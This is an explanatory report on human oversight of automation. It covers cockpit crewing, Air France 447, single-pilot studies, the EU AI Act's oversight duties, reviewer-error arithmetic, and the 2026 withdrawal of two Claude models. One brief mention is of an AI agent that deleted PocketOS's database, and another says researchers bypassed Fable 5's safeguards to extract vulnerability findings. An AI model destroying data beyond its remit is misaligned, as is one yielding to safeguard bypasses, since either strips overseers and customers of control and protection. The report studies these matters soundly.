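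EASA's survey recorded opinions, so it couldn't measure which risk was greater. Eight years later, a Lufthansa A321 flew for 10 minutes with no pilot supervision, which provided some evidence about the danger of leaving one pilot alone. Lufthansa had once required a cabin crew member to sit with the remaining pilot but had since changed the procedure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025).

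On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa Airbus with 205 people on board left the cockpit at 10:31:30. The co-pilot suffered a sudden medical emergency 36 seconds later. Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, reconstructed the next ten minutes in *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024). An air traffic controller called three times and got no reply. The captain returned at 10:39, tried the door several times and then entered the emergency code. The co-pilot, looking pale and moving strangely, managed to open the door before the code's timer ran out. The captain took control at 10:42 and landed in Madrid. Neither the co-pilot nor his medical examiners had known of the condition.

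The autopilot kept the aircraft flying throughout, so a machine successfully backed up a person, but only narrowly. During the emergency the co-pilot accidentally switched off one of the flight control computers and pressed a rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons, roughly the weight of 50 kg. Dieter Scholz, in notes on a copy of the report, points out that this force was within the range that can disconnect the autopilot. He adds that the co-pilot could also have knocked the door switch to "lock", which would have made the captain's emergency code useless, as it was on the Germanwings flight.

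EASA restored its original advice on 18 May 2026. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the Lufthansa incident and the experience of countries that require two people, including the US, China and Japan, and concludes that the extra risks don't outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. The advice still isn't binding, and an airline can use other measures if it shows they are equally safe.

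Under the new guidance, a flight attendant who serves as the second person in the cockpit operates the door and raises the alarm, but may not sit in a pilot's seat. The attendant needs training and more than a year's experience, and shouldn't be the senior member of the cabin crew, who may be needed elsewhere. The attendant only has to notice that something is badly wrong and let a pilot back in, whereas the EU AI Act requires two people to verify certain AI identifications, and both must be able to judge the answer. Having an attendant there would probably have saved most of the ten minutes on the Lufthansa flight. It is less certain that an attendant could stop a pilot who was determined to crash.

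### Bainbridge's argument and Air France 447

The other danger is that a pilot is present and healthy but can't take over tasks that the automation suddenly stops doing. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The operator must then watch the system and take over when it fails.

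People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. It is hard to pay attention for hours to a machine that almost never goes wrong. Failures are unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than someone who runs the process by hand every day. But skills fade without practice, and the operator has had little. After only watching, the operator may also not know what the process was doing just before the failure. Bainbridge's central irony is that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator.

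Better automation can make this worse. In an invented example, a pilot makes 1,500 long flights in a career, and the autopilot unexpectedly hands back control once in 1,000 flights on average. About 22% of pilots will never experience such an emergency. If engineers make the autopilot ten times as reliable, there will be a tenth as many emergencies, but 86% of pilots will never experience one. The next pilot to face an emergency will therefore almost certainly be doing so for the first time.

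The standard example is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The aircraft had three so that one faulty sensor wouldn't matter, but all three had the same design and were in the same ice, so this was a common-cause failure. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected.

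The aircraft could still fly, and the pilots needed only to keep it level with the engines at their normal power. Instead, one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain, who had left to rest a few minutes earlier, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three worked out what was happening, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

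The crash strongly supports the first half of Bainbridge's argument. The autopilot had flown the easy part and handed over at the hardest moment, with no warning and with unreliable instruments. The crash is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the pilots' skills, because the co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude and may never have had the skill. The stall warning also misled them, and it might have confused a well-practised pilot too. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

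Experiments help to separate these explanations. Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that pilots' recent flying experience affected how well they flew by hand, which fits the idea that skills fade. In 2013 Casner and colleagues gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots several emergencies, including a stall and an engine failure. The pilots coped when an emergency was presented as in routine training but had trouble when it came unexpectedly, so practising familiar drills is not enough to prepare pilots for unexpected emergencies. Both studies are more than a decade old, and the second is small, so they can't show how much skill today's pilots have lost.

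*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's point to training and procedures. It argues that safety engineers often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although their solutions would rarely work without it. The crew that saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash had no instructions that mentioned MCAS. Pilots trained only to follow checklists may lose the ability to handle situations that no checklist covers.

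### One pilot awake in the cruise

Airbus and Dassault have proposed going further by letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Some long flights now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting, and the change would let airlines use two, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Supporters argue it would ease a shortage of pilots and let the resting pilot sleep in a proper rest area instead of napping in the cockpit.

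EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. The researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator tests.

One set, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined what happens when the sleeping pilot has to wake up and help. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, planned to test ten crews twice each but could recruit only five, and tested each once. The pilots arrived at three in the morning. In two crews, the first officer had a full rest period of two and a half hours and slept for 99 minutes on average. In the other three, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

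The crews whose rest was interrupted handled the fire as quickly as those who had finished their rest, but there were too few crews for this to show much about whether waking a pilot suddenly is safe. One of the three woken pilots didn't feel fit to act, so the captain did everything alone. The pilots left at the controls reported more boredom and fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This is recent support for Bainbridge's view that people are poor at watching a machine that works.

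*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the other tests, run in September 2024 in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The lone pilot faced either a sick passenger whose condition got worse or the failure of two hydraulic systems. The "resting" pilot didn't sleep but waited in a briefing room or coffee bar, came back about two minutes after the call, and then had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes to imitate recovery from sleep. Most crews found that rule hard to follow. One lone pilot chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

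The project's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares the possible replacements for a second pilot with what that pilot does.

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill | Cameras and eye trackers, or visits from cabin crew | No instrument detects every kind of illness, and visits may come too late |
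| Catches mistakes | Software, or the lone pilot's own checks | Software can check only predictable tasks, and people miss their own errors |
| Takes over at once | A pilot who is asleep | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
| Covers toilet breaks | The lone pilot waits | Healthy pilots go about every two hours on average |

The sleeping pilot can take over only after somebody notices that the pilot at the controls is ill. In a 1971 simulation, a colleague in the next seat took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle illness. If a flight attendant looks in every 15 minutes, a collapse will go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. The sleeping pilot must then wake up and find out what the aircraft is doing.

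Sudden collapse is rare. Rutten and colleagues give a probability of about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is the risk per hour of flying, ten million hours of solo cruising a year would produce about ten collapses. With two pilots awake, the chance that both collapse independently in the same hour is about one in a trillion. The risk of losing both is higher than that, because one cause can disable both pilots. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, for example, each pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act, and a sleeping pilot may not manage it.

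EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot during cruise is as safe as two. It did not show that one pilot is more dangerous by some known amount. The tests involved few pilots, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would monitor the lone pilot and support handovers, so the researchers couldn't judge whether those systems would work. It is reasonable to require companies that want to remove a safeguard to supply that evidence.

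The economic case also looked weaker than expected. Rutten and colleagues assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, so they didn't expect airlines to save money.

Pilots' unions welcomed the conclusion. The US union ALPA, which campaigns with its international counterparts under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2", calls the judgement of two pilots "irreplaceable" in its *RCO Update* (2025). IFALPA, the international federation, told the UN's aviation agency that automation can't compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. European pilots' leaders saw the study as vindication, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, and they go further than EASA, which leaves open whether better technology could change the answer.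 Their opposition to the two-person rule in 2016 is consistent with this position, since a flight attendant on a spare seat can't replace a pilot.

The manufacturers still argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems and procedures can make up for the second pilot's absence. EASA has not rejected this, but under its plan they would first have to demonstrate, on flights with two pilots, the benefits of a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. EASA's 2026 advice is to avoid leaving a pilot alone even for a toilet break, whereas the rest periods in the tests lasted two and a half hours.

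### An automatic landing in Colorado

A machine can also take over when the pilots may be unable to fly. Garmin's Autoland system for small aircraft starts when a passenger presses a button, and it can also start by itself if it detects an emergency. It chooses an airport, alerts air traffic control, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway.

On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver with two pilots and no passengers on board. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming the landing, and *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (ABC News, 2025) reports that Garmin called it the system's first use in an emergency. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had been activated. The event is therefore well established, but the claim that it was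 the first comes from Garmin, the system's manufacturer.

FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland switched itself on. The pilots were conscious, and they chose to leave it on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. heise online's updated report, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, adds that they had put on oxygen masks.

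The King Air's pilots therefore kept the right to take back control, and they supervised Autoland while it flew. They knew which system had taken over and could switch it off. MCAS had also activated without a command from the pilots, but those pilots didn't know it existed and had to counteract it.

One success can't establish how reliable Autoland is, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The flight also didn't test Autoland with nobody on board able to correct it, which is the case where a backup matters most. For an airliner with one pilot asleep, an automatic landing system could cover the minutes before that pilot is fit to fly. But it would have to work on a much larger aircraft, and keep working when a failure also affects its own sensors, as the ice did on Air France 447.

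## The EU AI Act's oversight rules and whether overseers catch errors

The pilots near Denver could watch Autoland fly their aircraft and switch it off if it made a mistake. The EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems have similar powers. These systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Mona, the agent that hired baristas in Stockholm, would probably count as high-risk, though a shop's refund agent normally would not.

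The Act relies on people with the right powers and training to catch a system's mistakes. Experiments give only patchy evidence that they do, and in some of them people made the decisions worse.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, lists what overseers must be able to do. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical system that ranks job applicants.

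| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Notice that it has started to reject everyone with a career break |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Read a CV before looking at its rank |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
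| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | Interview an applicant it ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt all automatic rejections while someone investigates |

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make human oversight possible. It can build controls into the product, specify measures for its customers to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

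The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

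When an employer buys the ranking software, the provider has failed in its duty if the software offers no way to reverse a rejection. The employer has failed in its own duty if it assigns oversight to an intern who isn't allowed to reverse rejections, though neither article places a duty on the intern.

The Act doesn't require a person to look at every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper on the Act, points out that Article 14 requires someone who is able to override the system, rather than someone who is present. Either supervision or prior approval can therefore satisfy the article. Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers should catch, requires anyone to measure that share, or requires staff who can carry on the work after someone stops the system.

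The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a street camera to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two people who each miss 30% of false matches would both miss only 9% if their errors were independent, but they see the same image and the same suggested name, so they may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The waiver could cover many of the cases in which a false match leads to an arrest.

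### Delayed in Europe, voluntary in the US

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. The deadline for stand-alone systems such as the ranking software moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, the deadline is 2 August 2028, according to an annotated copy of *Article 26*. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback is real. For example, an employer could refuse to buy the software until the supplier shows that a reviewer can reverse a rejection.

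In the US, six AI developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

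The accord covers how developers control their own models, whereas Articles 14 and 26 cover people who oversee a system used in a bank or a police station. One aim of the accord, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. The American deadlines are only weeks away, but companies have promised to meet them without being legally required to.

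### Green's objection

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. He argues that most evidence shows people can't do the checking these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt.

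Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer should reject 96 of every 100 matches, which means doing nearly all the identification while starting from a misleading suggestion. Green thinks that no form of oversight could make this use acceptable, and that only a ban on police facial recognition would prevent such harms. If another kind of algorithm needs frequent overrides, he advises the agency to improve it, or to stop using it if that fails.

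Officers may also trust such a system too much. Green reports that police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Two officers with the same misplaced trust would confirm many of the same false matches, which weakens the case for the Act's double check.

Green's other main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

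He would require public agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This goes well beyond Article 14, which requires providers to make oversight possible but doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes.

The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many of these systems agencies would have rejected without the rules. It is easier to study whether people can do the checking that the rules require.

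### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, was the largest review of experiments on people working with AI as of 2024. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

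The average hides a large difference. If people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both. If the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

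Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. This poses a difficulty for oversight rules, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it does a job better than their staff, and staff are least able to correct it in those cases.

These experiments are old, and few of them used generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people judge AI output, adds that the review found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been disappearing as AI and the experiments changed.

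In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up covering 420 papers on generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some individual figures may be wrong. Still, the pattern closely matches the team's earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

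Automation bias explains part of the loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment shows how far experts can be misled, but not how often a real product misleads them.

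Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their expertise.

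The European Commission's own experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds. According to the Commission's summary, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions, both of which the Act treats as high-risk. They were as likely to follow advice from an AI that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair. Replacing the discriminatory AI with the fair one reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, because the participants' own biases still affected their choices (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

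Training and better displays might help, as Articles 14 and 26 assume, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Green cites findings that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 set of three user studies, describes a screen that spelled out an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, so a company that relied on its reviewers' opinions of such a screen would probably overestimate its benefit.

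AI can help people review other people's work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster than those without it. This is good evidence for giving reviewers AI tools, but it doesn't show that reviewers would catch the tools' own mistakes.

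Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which people knew their answers were being studied. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work uses artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in their jobs has only just begun.

### How a good reviewer can add errors

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000, catches 70% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct decisions.

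- Errors corrected: 0.70 × 200 = 140, which leaves 60.
- New errors: 0.05 × 9,800 = 490.
- Errors after review: 60 + 490 = 550.

The reviewer upholds 95% of the AI's correct decisions and overturns 70% of its wrong ones, yet errors nearly triple. The AI makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a small rate of mistaken reversals adds many errors. Of the 630 decisions the reviewer overturns, only 140, or 22%, were wrong.

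Review reduces errors only if it corrects more than it adds. If e is the share of wrong decisions among those the reviewer sees, this means

0.70 × e > 0.05 × (1 − e), or e > 6.7%.

The bank's overall error rate is 2%, so checking every case does harm. But the bank could send the reviewer only the cases where the AI is least sure. If 1,000 doubtful cases contain 120 of the 200 errors, the error rate among those cases is 12%, and review helps.

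| What the reviewer checks | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Everything | 140 | 490 | 550 |
| 1,000 doubtful cases with 120 errors | 84 | 44 | 160 |
| 1,000 doubtful cases with 60 errors | 42 | 47 | 205 |
| The cases with 120 errors, but catching 40% and wrongly overturning 10% | 48 | 88 | 240 |
| Everything, with a second person confirming each reversal | 126 | 98 | 172 |

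The benefit depends on how closely the cases rated uncertain match the ones the AI gets wrong. Reviewing only the uncertain cases takes a tenth of the work of checking everything, but if they contain only 60 errors, the review does slightly more harm than good.

Doubtful cases are also likely to be hard for people, so the reviewer may do worse on them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but brought no statistically significant gain on those it had answered wrongly. As a possible remedy, Green mentions having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer.

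In the last row of the table, a second person must agree before the bank reverses a decision. The figures assume that the second person accepts 90% of the good reversals and 20% of the mistaken ones. The bank needs only 630 extra checks and makes 172 errors instead of 550. Some US agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, though Green lists this among the ideas that still need testing.

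Real reviewers may do worse than the hypothetical one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, a review of all 10,000 loans would correct 88 errors and add 980, leaving 1,092. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the experts often disagreed with an output without changing their own rating. Planted errors also made up about a quarter of what they checked, and people who see that many mistakes may become quicker to object.

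Reviewing only doubtful cases also misses errors in decisions the AI was sure about. In the bank's example, there are 80 errors among 9,000 such decisions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar problem in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. With an AI that flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, checking flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of other cases brought 25 down to the target. The bank could likewise check a random sample of the confident decisions, as a software team can with unread code, without letting a single reviewer overturn any of them.

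### Appeals, blame and rare disasters

Oversight also has purposes besides catching errors. Someone denied a loan or a job may want to explain facts the system didn't have, and needs a person with the power to act on them. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention in automated decisions to fairness.

Appeals may also be an efficient way to choose cases for review, since people who know they have been treated wrongly are more likely to complain. Suppose 400 of the bank's applicants appeal and 100 of them have a wrong decision. The same reviewer would correct 70 errors and add 15, leaving 145 overall, fewer than if the reviewer checked the cases where the AI was least confident. But applicants won't appeal against loans they were wrongly granted. Green adds that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal,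 and that a correction can come long after the harm.

A second argument concerns accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test called "tracing", which says responsibility should lead back to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. Many overseers would fail this test. A loan officer who has two minutes per case and didn't choose the software has little influence over its errors. Reviewers of AI-written code have the same problem when changes arrive faster than anyone can read them.

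The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that such a person can still get the blame. She called the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green applies her argument to government, where an agency can take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame the front-line worker for its failures. In Detroit, the detective was disciplined although the police leadership and the vendors had chosen to deploy the system.

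Article 26 offers some protection because it requires the deployer to give its overseers authority and support. A bank that gives its loan officer two minutes per case would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement. The person who set the workload should answer for its effects, and a record of who chose the software, the staffing and the threshold for review would make that person easier to identify.

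Preventing rare disasters may be the best reason to accept some extra errors from a reviewer. Suppose 10 of the AI's 200 errors cost £100,000 each and the other 190 cost £100 each. Without review, the errors cost £1,019,000. If the reviewer catches 70% of both kinds but adds 490 errors at £100 each, the total cost falls to £354,700, even though the number of errors rises to 550. As with the telecoms company's late fees, the cost of an error matters as much as its frequency. But if seven of the reviewer's 490 errors also cost £100,000 each, review no longer saves money.

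Experiments can't easily show whether people catch disasters, because a test needs many errors and a disaster may happen only once in several years. Bainbridge's argument about watching reliable machines suggests that people would be worse at catching disasters than the errors planted in experiments.

The power to stop a system avoids some of these difficulties, but most of the experiments don't test it. Suppose 150 of the bank's 200 errors come from a faulty update that wrongly refuses every self-employed applicant one morning. An overseer who notices the pattern after 30 refusals and stops the system prevents the other 120 without reversing any correct decisions, although good applicants also have to wait until it restarts. Noticing a run of identical refusals is easier than judging each loan, provided someone is looking at the totals. Knight Capital's staff had the power to stop their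 system but no rule for when to use it. The bank could tell its overseer to stop the system if refusals in any group double within an hour, and to investigate the cause afterwards.

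## The sudden withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

A bank's own overseer can stop its AI system, and so can the company that supplies the model or a government with power over that company. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched them off for every customer because of a US government order.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defence against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief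 executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else.

The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own employees, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Even American companies with only American staff lost access to models that the order still allowed them to use.

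Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Officials said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July and to the big cloud services soon afterwards.

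### Ninety minutes for Anthropic and none for customers

Many reports say the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's public statements don't mention this deadline, but several news organisations heard about it from anonymous sources close to the events. Their accounts disagree about when the 90 minutes began.

| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take the models down | An Anthropic source quoted by Axios |
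| 5:21 pm | The written order arrives, with immediate effect | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | IsDown, which tracks outages |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the 90-minute deadline and places it before the written order, as do Herrera and Nolan. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead counts the 90 minutes from the order. The earlier time is more likely, because a person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that its chief executive was on the phone with officials by about 1:15 pm. Whichever timing is right, the models stayed online after the 90 minutes ran out.

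Officials describe a longer effort. One told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Both accounts may be right if officials only made requests in the morning talks and then gave an ultimatum in the afternoon call.

Customers got no such warning. Anthropic apologised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) for having to disable the models "abruptly". A warning after the 1 pm call would have given customers almost eight hours before the notice on Anthropic's status page, which is recorded in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic was still arguing with officials that afternoon and may have hoped that no warning would be necessary.

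An ordinary model retirement gives customers far more notice. On 3 September, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove four models from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 2 October, and suggested a replacement for each. A company that can switch models in 29 days may still be unable to switch immediately.

### An agent in the middle of a job

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model it still offered to everyone. The effect on customers depended on how they had been using Fable 5.

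| Use of Fable 5 | After the withdrawal | Work for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A new session in one of Anthropic's products | Starts on the user's default model or Opus 4.8 | Check that this model can do the job |
| A session already running | Ends with an error | Find out how far the agent got, then restart |
| The customer's own software, which requests Fable 5 by name | Every request fails | Change the model name and anything else that depends on it |

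The first case looks harmless but can be the hardest to notice. An employee who starts a difficult analysis on Friday night may not see that a weaker model is doing it, whereas someone who gets an error can at least see that the work has stopped.

When Fable 5's safety filters block a request, Anthropic's apps automatically rerun it on an Opus model and label the answer with that model's name, according to Anthropic's support page on the fallback. Customers who send requests directly from their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. It handles one blocked request at a time and wasn't designed for the loss of the whole model, but a customer who had set it up would already have written some of the code for switching models.

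Suppose a wholesaler's agent is paying 400 supplier invoices on Friday evening. For each one, it checks the order, sends the payment and marks the invoice as paid. The model is withdrawn after the agent has sent payment 238 but before it has marked invoice 238 as paid.

If the only record of progress is in the agent's session, whoever takes over may start again from the first invoice. Repeating all 238 payments, at an average of £500 each, would total £119,000. A list of completed invoices kept outside the agent would prevent 237 of the duplicates, but it would still show invoice 238 as unpaid. To prevent that duplicate too, the wholesaler can give each payment a fixed reference number and have the payment system reject any number it has already received. This hard limit works whether the replacement is Opus 4.8, another company's model or a clerk.

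### The documented effects on customers

The best evidence comes from companies that offer Claude to their own users. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot and apologised, but kept the other Claude models. Netlify, which hosts websites and forwards its customers' requests to AI models, reported that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Its notice, preserved in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), appeared more than seven hours after Anthropic's, so a business that watched only Netlify's status page would have learned of the problem on Saturday morning.

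Customers who bought the same model through another company also lost access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions".

SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter in which security professionals asked the government to lift the order. It also quotes a chief executive who said that restricting AI leaves defenders at a disadvantage against attackers. These arguments are about what defenders could lose and include no measurements of actual losses, and some of the people making them run security companies. Stories from firms that sell tools for switching between models deserve even less weight, because those firms profit from customers' fear of being cut off.

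None of this shows that any organisation's operations stopped, which isn't surprising, since few companies can rebuild an important process around a new model in three days. Most of those that had moved work to Fable 5 presumably still had their instructions and code from the week before. The episode is therefore a good test of how much notice customers get and how quickly they can switch, but we can learn little from it about what would happen to a company that had relied on one model for two years.

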